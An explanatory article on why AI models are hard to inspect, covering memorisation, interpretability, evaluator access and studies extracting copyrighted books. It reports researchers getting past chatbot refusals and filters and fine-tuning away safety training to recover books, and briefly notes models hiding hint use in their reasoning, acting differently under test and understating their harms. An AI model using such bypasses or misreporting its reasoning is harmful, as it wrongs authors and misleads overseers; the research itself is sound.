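# Inspecting AI models: why it is hard to find out what a model contains, and what access outsiders should have

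## What a language model contains and who can look at it

A large language model is the AI system behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It consists of a design and a file of numbers, usually billions of them, which a developer sets by training the system on text. Inspecting a model means finding out what those numbers hold, including which texts the model can reproduce, what it can do and how it tends to behave. Authors, regulators and safety researchers all have reasons to want this information. Most of them cannot inspect the models themselves, because the companies with the most capable ones keep the file private, along with most records of how they made it. Even these companies understand their models poorly. Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how models do most of the things they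 do.

### How text becomes weights

Training starts with text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability, called the token probability, for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over tens of thousands of candidates. The training program computes a penalty based on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, usually the negative logarithm of that probability. It then shifts each of the model's numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats the process on more text.

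A language model's weights are numbers that stay fixed once training stops. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes an input, so they change with every input.

Every passage in the training text adjusts the same weights, so no document is stored in a place of its own, and no log records which passage changed which weight. The weights also have far too little capacity to hold a full copy of the text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cite a model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes. To measure storage capacity, they trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model must store outright whatever it retains. They found a maximum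 of about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the 8-billion-weight model could store 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of its training text. Text compresses well, which narrows this gap but does not come close to closing it. The 3.6-bit figure is also uncertain, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same kind of measurement to other small models and got about 0.8 bits.

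Language models do not store facts in a table either. Anthropic's researchers traced the activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that the model combined a representation of Dallas being in Texas with a separate one of Austin being the capital of Texas. When they swapped the Texas representation for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which would not happen if the model had simply stored the question with its answer. But the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, so nobody can use it to list everything a model contains.

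### Memorised text, abilities and tendencies

A language model has memorised a specific training text, such as part of a novel, when its weights encode the text so that the model can reproduce it. Getting the text back out is called extraction. Researchers have extracted long stretches of published books, so average capacity figures don't rule out memorisation of long passages. But matching output doesn't by itself prove memorisation. Morris and colleagues point out that a contrived prompt can make a model produce almost any string, and that a model can correctly answer a sum it never saw in training.

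Their own measure relies on compression. A model that assigns a text the probability *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits, so a text that the model predicts well takes up little space. They compare the inspected model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language:

memorised bits = log₂ max(*p*_inspected, *p*_reference) − log₂ *p*_reference

If the reference model needs 900 bits to encode a paragraph and the inspected model needs only 100, the inspected model has memorised 800 bits of it. If both need 100, the paragraph was easy to predict. To run this calculation, an outsider needs a suitable reference model and the inspected model's token probabilities, which a developer can withhold.

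A government worried about cyberattacks wants to know what a model can do, even if the model never does it in ordinary use. One successful test shows that the model has an ability, but a failed test is only weak evidence that it doesn't, since the tester may have prompted badly, run out of time or met a refusal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access reduces the number of dangerous abilities testers miss, and this is their main technical argument for it.

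Tendencies are even harder to identify because they are patterns in what a model does across many situations, so no single run can establish one or rule it out. They include any goal that training has given the model, such as pleasing whoever grades its work. Tests cover a small share of the situations a model will meet, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

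### Why the model's own answers are weak evidence

The simplest way to inspect a model is to ask it what it is, but its answer is weak evidence, first because it has no record of its own training to consult. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Google's gemini-2.0-flash whether it was Claude, it typically answered that it was and that Anthropic had trained it. A developer can train a model to give the right name, but that name is then just a learned phrase. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about models that correctly call themselves transformers without having examined themselves.

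According to the same paper, models sometimes claim knowledge they lack and deny knowledge they have. Anthropic found part of the mechanism in Claude. A circuit that is on by default makes Claude answer that it has too little information. For a famous name such as Michael Jordan, a representation of "known entity" switches that circuit off. When the researchers activated this representation artificially, Claude asserted quite consistently that an unknown person called Michael Batkin plays chess. The representation also wrongly switches off the circuit without intervention, when a name is familiar but Claude has no other information about the person. Whether Claude answers "I don't know" therefore depends on how familiar the name is, and is only loosely related to what the weights contain about the person.

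Refusals are worse evidence, because developers deliberately train models to refuse. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, required them to decline requests for copyrighted song lyrics, private phone numbers and detailed weapons instructions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has since reorganised the rules around five values, as it explained in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In the 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledged that framing matters. For example, a model should refuse tips on getting away with shoplifting, but list common shoplifting methods for a shop owner who wants to prevent it. A refusal to provide lyrics is therefore evidence about the request and doesn't show whether the lyrics are in the weights.

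A second phase of training turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example dialogues, then adjust it towards answers that people, or a model trained on people's choices, prefer. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) studied how this training affects statements about consciousness in two families of open models, using 66 checkpoints and the published training texts. The stock denial of being conscious was almost absent from the vast first-phase text but frequent in the small set of example dialogues. She concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained claim to it. Her models were small, with at most 1.4 billion weights, so the finding may not apply in detail to commercial assistants.

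In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve models, including commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They measured each model on nine tests of behaviour, such as how often it drops a correct answer when a user pushes back, and asked it to predict its own rates. The predictions barely correlated with the measured behaviour (0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves did about as well, at 0.28. Predicting each model's behaviour from the average measured behaviour of the other models reached 0.53. On some of the tests, the models behave so alike that there is little for any of them to know about itself. But on the two tests of whether agents follow policies, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the model, and self-predictions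 still correlated with behaviour at only 0.01 and 0.08. The models also understated their own harmful behaviour compared with their answers about AI agents in general.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Users often see only a summary of the unedited, or "raw", version. The chain of thought reveals more than the answer alone, but it is still output and may not show how the model reached its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers planted hints in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts. Explanations that models give after answering can also be inaccurate. Claude added 36 and 59 by running a rough estimate alongside an exact calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had done so, it described the schoolbook method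 of carrying the one.

There is some evidence that language models can report on their internal state. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of three open models at one of ten positions, left the input text unchanged, and asked where the change was. The models named the right position 44 to 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. This ability is limited, however. The researchers had selected the concepts that worked best, and under one labelling of the positions, a model correctly reported "none" in only 13 percent of the runs without a change. Detecting a planted change is also much less than listing the books a model was trained on.

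### What an inspector can be shown

If questioning the model is not enough, what an inspector can find out depends on the access the developer gives. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access lets the evaluator examine or alter weights and activations, directly or through a controlled tool.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | A question that needs it |
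|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs | Given the first page of a novel, does the model continue it word for word? |
| Grey-box | Also token probabilities, raw chain of thought, versions without safeguards, answers from earlier checkpoints | When the model refuses, could it have answered? |
| White-box | Also activations, weights, checkpoint files | Did the calculation in the chain of thought take place? |
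| Access to the developer | Training data, training records, staff | Where did the developer get the novel? |

Token probabilities help inspectors measure rare behavior. A passage that the model would produce once in ten thousand attempts will almost never appear in a hundred samples, but an inspector with token probabilities can read its probability directly. White-box access can expose problems that a reader of the raw chain of thought would have no reason to suspect. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, its reasoning text described a calculation, but their tools found no trace of one.

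The last row is outside the scale because someone with a model's complete weights cannot tell whether the company bought a book or downloaded a pirated copy. Finding out requires purchase records or an employee who remembers. Authors also define the access terms differently. Charnock and colleagues count raw chain of thought, checkpoints and versions without safety training as black-box, and a limited view of activations as grey-box, so "black-box" can mean different things in different evaluation reports.

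### Secrecy and the case for looking

Developers' most general reason for refusing access is to protect trade secrets. The law protects commercially valuable information as a trade secret as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so careless disclosure can end the protection. Even small disclosures can reveal more than they seem to. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator can work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from token probabilities alone.

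Theft of the weights is the extreme case, because whoever copies the file has the model and can train its safeguards away. A rival can also copy much of what a better model does without stealing the file, by training its own model on the better one's outputs. This is called distillation, and reasoning text is especially good material for it. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises tests by OpenAI in which student models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries. OpenAI cut the success rate of attacks that extract hidden reasoning from 54.0 percent on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), its own measures reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. O’Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need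 it, since it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Both sides have a point, and their conflict is a problem for evaluators, who most need to read the same text that competitors most want to copy.

Inspection also creates a risk of misuse, because an evaluator who learns how to get past a model's filters knows something that would help an attacker. Training data may contain personal details about people who never agreed to any inspection. There are legal risks too. A list of training documents would help identify possible claimants against the developer. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, describes how outside researchers risk claims for breach of contract or copyright infringement.

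Most of these reasons concern leaks. They justify choosing inspectors carefully, binding them by contract and having them work through controlled tools, and both NTIA and Charnock and colleagues recommend measures of that kind. But an inspector who leaks nothing and reports honestly can still create legal exposure or cause the reputational damage that Charnock and colleagues list among the security risks. Where those are the real motives for secrecy, better safeguards will not persuade developers to grant access.

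This is also why outsiders are reluctant to leave inspection to the developer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that commercial priorities constrain internal reviews, and that independent reviewers bring other methods and find blind spots. They go too far in describing black-box testing as mostly asking a machine whether it is safe, since a good black-box test examines what the model does, but their point about conflicts of interest does not depend on that description. Some commenters to NTIA wanted creators and individuals to be able to request access to datasets to find their own works or personal data. Another commenter pointed to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which embeds a team in every major bank in the city, and argued that auditors should be able to do whatever a thief could do with stolen weights.

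If a developer agrees to give outsiders access, a few people see the weights, the logs or the data, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and the public gets a report. Readers of the report cannot repeat the tests, and they may not know what the developer withheld from the evaluators or removed before publication. This makes it hard for them to judge whether to trust the report.

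## Recovering books from language models

Anyone who owns a novel can compare it with a language model's output, so outsiders can look for memorised books without the developer's help. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues were the first to get a language model to output passages of its training text word for word. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got similar passages out of ChatGPT, although OpenAI had trained it to behave as an assistant. Those passages were short, but researchers have since recovered whole books and worked out how to tell a memorised passage from one the model produced by chance.

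### The probability of a passage

The usual test for memorisation is to give a model the first half of a passage, take the most probable token at every step, and check whether the result matches the second half. But language models normally draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce the second half on one try and something else on the next. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that a model would produce the second half.

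They could do this because they studied open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The first version of the study covered 13 of these models, and the current version covers 17. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta has said it used to train its first Llama models.

The researchers took passages of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and treated the last 50, about 38 words, as the target. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability *P* of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

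*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first target token given the prompt, *p*₂ is the probability of the second given the prompt and the first token, and so on. The researchers run the real text through the model once and read off all 50 probabilities.

Because *P* is the product of 50 token probabilities, small differences in those probabilities change *P* greatly. If every token has a probability of 0.99, *P* is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and the model is more likely than not to produce the passage on the first try. At 0.90 per token, *P* is only about 0.005. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, so at 0.90 per token it takes about 134 tries to have an even chance of getting the passage at least once. At 0.50 per token, *P* is about one in a quadrillion.

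A language model can have a high chance of reproducing some book passages exactly. Given 25 tokens of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a 36 percent chance of producing the next 275 tokens exactly, which requires an average probability above 0.996 per token.

To cover a whole book, the researchers tested a passage starting at every tenth character, which came to about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated how much of the book fell within at least one target that the model would produce with a given probability.

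### Which books the models had memorised

The results depended heavily on both the book and the model. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Book | Share of the book with *P* of at least 50% | At least 10% | At least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
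| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.34% |

Results for most of the 50 books in the study were similar to those for *Sandman Slim*, but Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised almost all of *1984*. Models generally memorised more of very popular books, probably because other documents in the training data repeat their text. But popularity and model size don't fully determine how much a model memorises. Pythia memorised practically none of Harry Potter, although the book was in its training data, and DeepSeek V1 67B memorised much less of it than Llama models of about the same size. For one well-known sentence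 from *The Great Gatsby*, the 30-billion-weight version of Llama 1 had a 35 percent chance of an exact completion, while the 65-billion-weight version had only a 21 percent chance.

High probabilities for separate passages don't guarantee that a model can produce a book from start to finish, so the researchers tried it with Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it the first line of chapter one and then kept feeding its own output back to it. After nine attempts with different settings, they had a nearly identical copy of the first Harry Potter book, with a word-level similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the researchers inserted the next chapter heading themselves. Outsiders can seldom check a finding about a language model as thoroughly as this one, which anyone with suitable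 computers can reproduce because the method involved no random choices and Meta has published the weights.

These figures leave out passages that a model reproduces with a word or two changed. Counting those is hard, because a 50-token passage has over a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens, even with a vocabulary of only 32,000. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, instead followed only the most probable continuations and added up the probabilities of those close to the original. This gives a minimum probability of a near copy using about as much computation as 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate by sampling can take about 100,000 samples. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14 percent chance of producing an exact copy and at least a 36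 percent chance of producing a near copy. On Wikipedia text, including near copies raised the share of passages extracted from another open model, OLMo 2 32B, from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

### Ruling out lucky guesses

A model could also complete a passage correctly because the wording is predictable, so the 2025 study ignored every passage with a *P* below 0.01 percent, an average probability of about 0.83 per token. An arbitrary run of 50 tokens would score far lower. Pythia's failure on Harry Potter also suggests that a general grasp of English isn't enough to predict the book's wording. But Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that a fluent model selects from far fewer continuations than random typing would, and they left open how low a probability could be and still count as evidence.

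A later study by several of the same researchers, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), found a way to set that limit by running the same test on text outside the model's training data. The researchers began with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, and compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff with 5,000 from after it. With 10-token targets, the model completed 7.5 percent of the passages it was trained on and about 1.8 percent of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions at that length could be guesswork. With 50-token targets, it completed 0.74 percent of the passages it was trained on and one later passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

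For books, the researchers paired each title with a newer one by the same author. They paired *The Hunger Games* with Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. After removing quotations from earlier works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", they used the highest passage score in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. The 2025 study's threshold of 10⁻⁴ was cautious by comparison, at least 17 orders of magnitude higher. One book is a small sample of what an author might have written, and a different comparison title would change the threshold somewhat, but hardly by that much.

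### Commercial models without token probabilities

The companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish their models' weights, and they train their products to refuse requests for copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these products in August and September 2025 with only black-box access. They supplied a few words from the opening of a book and collected the model's continuation in instalments, sometimes over hundreds of requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 continued the text from the start, but the researchers had to overcome initial refusals from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

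Without token probabilities, the researchers had to judge memorisation from the output alone. They defined near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, as the share of a book's words that appear in the output in long, nearly exact blocks:

nv-recall = words matched in blocks of at least 100 words ÷ words in the book

A computer first finds runs of words that appear in the same order in both texts. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. Two 60-word runs with a four-word gap between them would count as 120 matched words, while either run alone would not count. The measure ignores text that the model reproduces out of order, and it counts a passage once however often the model repeats it. It is therefore more likely to miss memorised text than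 to count a chance match.

The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book. The costs are for the continuation requests.

| Model | Refusals to overcome at the start | nv-recall | Longest block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

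For comparison, the longest string Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 was slightly over 4,000 characters. Claude also reproduced more than 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* (the last two are out of copyright in the United States). Even GPT-4.1's 4 percent of Harry Potter is about 3,200 words. Getting it to start took roughly 20 times as many attempts as with Claude, and it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter.

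Most of the other runs recovered far less, usually 10 percent of the book or under. For one of the 13 books, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, the first step failed with all four models. When the researchers tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model wrote its own version with the same characters and similar events, and scored zero. As a check, they tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. Extraction failed with all four, as it should if the method detects memorisation and not just good writing.

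The scores can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each one and mostly reported the best run. They also chose mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised, so the scores are weak evidence of how much of a typical book can be recovered.

The scores also don't describe the chatbots people use now, because the developers have since replaced all four models. The newer models have different weights and may have different training data and filters. The researchers told the companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. When the 90 days ended, their procedure still worked on some of the systems, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application. Outsiders can't repeat a test on a model once a company withdraws it completely, but they can keep testing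 a downloaded copy of Llama, which doesn't change.

### What fine-tuning brought back

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and several developers sell it as a service. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, used it to test whether safety training removes memorised books or only stops the model from reciting them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose. They then gave each model summaries of passages from books not used in the fine-tuning, and compared its output with the originals. They tested 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors.

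Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of any of these books. Afterwards, the three models reproduced up to about 460 consecutive words. Models fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami also reproduced text by Margaret Atwood, Stephen King and many others, so they must have learned that text before fine-tuning. In a test on Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while machine-written stories had much less effect.

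The researchers could look at this more directly in Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta has published its weights from both before and after assistant training. They measured coverage, the share of a book's words that appear in the model's outputs within a matching run of at least five words. The version without assistant training reached coverage of up to 92 percent and reproduced up to 2,680 words in a row. Assistant training reduced coverage to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, depending on the book. After the researchers fine-tuned the assistant-trained version on Murakami, coverage rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent.

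The study's best-known claim is that fine-tuned models reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. This is also a coverage figure, and it's much weaker than an nv-recall of the same size. The researchers generated 100 outputs for every passage and pooled the matches, so a book can score highly even if no single output contains much of it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the measure is invalid. A five-word match is too short to rule out coincidence, and researchers in the field normally require about 37 words. The summaries also give the model names, events and phrases in their original order, so it might produce a short match without having memorized the text. The researchers removed matches that shared a five-word run with the summary, but this wouldn't catch matches that the model had assembled from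 different parts of the summary.

Cooper's main complaint is that the study did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would be the obvious check. He points out that GPT-4o still scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on machine-written stories, which the study describes as close to zero extraction. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20 and 51 percent even though no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the passage in question.

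Liu and colleagues partly address this in the current version of the study. When they scored outputs written for one book against an unrelated book, coverage averaged 11 percent, compared with 49 percent for real matches in the tests across authors. They also found almost no correlation between how much of a passage its summary revealed and the longest run that the model reproduced. Neither check replaces a test on unseen books, because an unrelated book shares no characters or plot with the summary, and the longest run is weak evidence about the short ones.

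Their breakdown by length also supports Cooper's headline number. In the tests across authors, 77 percent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. These long runs therefore made up about 3 percent of the average book, but much more of a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and 44 percent each of *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*.

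Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorised text. He is not a sceptic about memorisation, since he co-wrote the other four studies described here, but this also means that much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers. The safest reading is that fine-tuning brought back long passages of some famous books, and that nobody yet knows how much of the rest it brought back.

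### Filters and developers' assurances

Even this narrower result bears on what developers have said about their models. Liu and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Google told the office much the same. A model that can produce most of *Coraline* in long exact runs has stored its text in some form, even though the weights contain no readable file of the book.

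Developers also point to their safeguards, and judges in copyright cases have taken such measures into account. An output filter checks text on its way to the user and blocks what it recognises. Google's filter lowered some of Gemini's scores, because Gemini often returned an empty response with a notice naming the book it had been about to quote. But 42 percent of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* came through in runs of at least 50 words. A filter also does not change the model's weights, and it protects only the service it is attached to, so anyone who downloads Llama or DeepSeek can run the model without one.

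A company whose chatbot rarely recites books may therefore still be wrong to say that its model doesn't contain them. Tests of the ordinary chatbot can't settle this, because the results depend on the refusals and the filter as well as the weights. An outsider who wants to know what the weights contain needs the weights themselves, or at least a version of the model without the safeguards.

### Why a failed extraction proves little

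If a model reproduces a long passage that the prompt didn't supply, and does so far more readily than it produces comparable unseen text, the only plausible explanation is that it has memorised the passage. These conditions matter because any capable model will repeat a sentence when asked to, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. A subtler method searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence. Cooper and colleagues used it to get Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also got the model to produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, which it can't have memorised because he made it in 2026, years after Meta trained the model.

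Extraction also doesn't show which copy of the text the model learned from. A model might have learned a passage from reviews, fan sites or study guides. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest runs from each book. About 90 percent of the runs longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13 percent had no match when the researchers ignored capitalization and punctuation. All but one of the 81 books were in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection. This is decent circumstantial evidence that the developers trained on complete pirated copies, though the developers' own records would be much better evidence.

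A failed extraction is weak evidence that a model does not contain a book, for the same reasons that a failed test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. For example, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after one chapter of Harry Potter, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text from that book and others when they started again from the beginning of each chapter and repeated the requests it had refused.

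Some memorised text is practically impossible to extract by sampling. In Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* scored above a threshold set using Dan Brown's newer book, so by that standard the model had memorised it. But only 12.3 percent of the novel was likely to appear exactly within 100,000 tries. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand tries a second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose reserving the term "extractable" for memorised text that can be obtained in a realistic number of tries. A tester with black-box access could have found only the smaller share of the novel, because detecting the larger share requires the token probabilities.

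Failure to recover a book is even weaker evidence about the training data, as Pythia and Harry Potter show. An author who can't get a chatbot to reproduce her novel still doesn't know whether the developer used it. Statistical tests of membership try to answer that question without needing the model to reproduce any text.

### How much this matters in ordinary use

Developers can reply that these results are exceptional. Most books yield little, and the researchers chose many of their titles because they expected them to yield a lot. The methods are also nothing like ordinary use. A user would have to deliberately ask a chatbot to continue a novel several hundred times, and spending $120 to extract a book makes little sense when a shop sells it for a few dollars. The fine-tuning experiments were even less practical. Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500,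 or about $140 per book. The summaries came from the books themselves, so a pirate would already need to own a copy. The 2025 study also concluded that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

This is a good answer to the fear that chatbots will replace bookshops, but a weaker one for an author who wants to know about one particular book. An average over thousands of titles doesn't show how much of J.K. Rowling's *Harry Potter* or Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* can be recovered. The studies had to test each book separately, and the amount recovered ranged from almost nothing to almost everything. For Gemini and Grok, recovery was also cheap, and the researchers didn't have to get past a refusal first.

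Fine-tuned models can also recite text the prompt didn't ask for. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a summary of one passage, it sometimes reproduced a different passage from the same book. About 40 percent of its word-for-word matches of more than 20 words arose this way. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. A novelist who uses a fine-tuned writing tool could therefore end up with someone else's sentences in her draft and have no reason to suspect it.

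## Testing whether a document was in the training data

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a document was in a model's training data (a "member") or not (a "non-member"). *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested classification models from commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. One of the datasets held hospital discharge records, where learning that someone's record was a member is enough to reveal that they were a patient. Researchers later applied such tests to language models and reported high scores, but many of these came from flaws in the benchmarks.

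### How the test works

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text, so a text with an unusually high probability is more likely to have been in the training data. In the simplest test, the tester computes the text's loss, which is the training penalty averaged over its tokens, and labels the text a member of the training data if the loss is below a chosen threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) uses this test as its introductory example.

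The weakness of this version is that some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. A press release full of stock phrases can have a lower loss than a poem from the training data. A better version therefore subtracts the result from a reference model that did not train on the document, much as Morris and colleagues do to count memorised bits:

score = average log *p*_inspected − average log *p*_reference

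The press release now scores about zero because both models predict it equally well, while the poem scores above zero if training raised its probability.

Both versions require grey-box access because they use token probabilities. The second also needs a reference model that is as similar as possible to the inspected model but was not trained on the document, and few outsiders can train such a model.

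Researchers report the results of these tests as an AUC or a detection rate. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen document from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen document from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection rate is the share of training documents that the test catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of outside documents that it wrongly flags. Accusing a developer over one document requires a good detection rate with very few false alarms, which a fairly high AUC doesn't guarantee.

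### Benchmarks that a calendar could solve

To check a membership test, researchers need texts that they already know were or weren't in the training data. For models with secret training data, they often relied on dates. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, treats Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events after the start of 2023 as non-members. But a page that mentions 2023 can't have been written before 2017, so its text can reveal which group it belongs to without any use of the model.

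Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" classifiers that did this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. The classifiers used only the texts, and they beat the best published attack on all eight benchmarks in the study. The table shows the detection rates for five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Texts | False alarms allowed | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
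|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and after 2023 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg | Books from Project Gutenberg | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | Image captions from two related collections | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| ArXiv, all against one month | Scientific papers from before March 2023 and from that month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| ArXiv, month against month | Scientific papers from February and March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

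Some of the blind methods were very simple. For WikiMIA, a rule that only looked for dates in the text caught 52.3 percent of members, more than the best attack. For the first arXiv benchmark, Das and colleagues labelled a paper a member if it cited only work from before 2022. The second arXiv benchmark used adjacent months to remove the problem, but the vocabulary had still shifted. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which was released in March, or a label from a conference with a March deadline.

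These results show that the benchmarks could not establish whether the attacks extracted any information from the models, since a higher score was possible without using a model.

Repairing a benchmark is also difficult. Some researchers started with a random split into training and held-out texts, then removed held-out texts that overlapped heavily with the training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, explain why this creates a new difference between the two sets. If two near-identical rare documents are both in the training set, deduplication ordinarily removes one of them. If both are in the held-out set, both remain, because the cleaning compares held-out texts only with the training set. On some parts of a benchmark built this way, a blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.86.

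### What remains when the comparison is fair

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using models whose developers publish the training data, its order and intermediate checkpoints. The order is random, so texts from just before and just after a checkpoint differ only by chance. The model at that checkpoint was trained on the earlier texts but not the later ones. Blind classifiers had an AUC of about 0.5 on this split, as they should. Six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights also scored about 0.5, and none did significantly better than chance.

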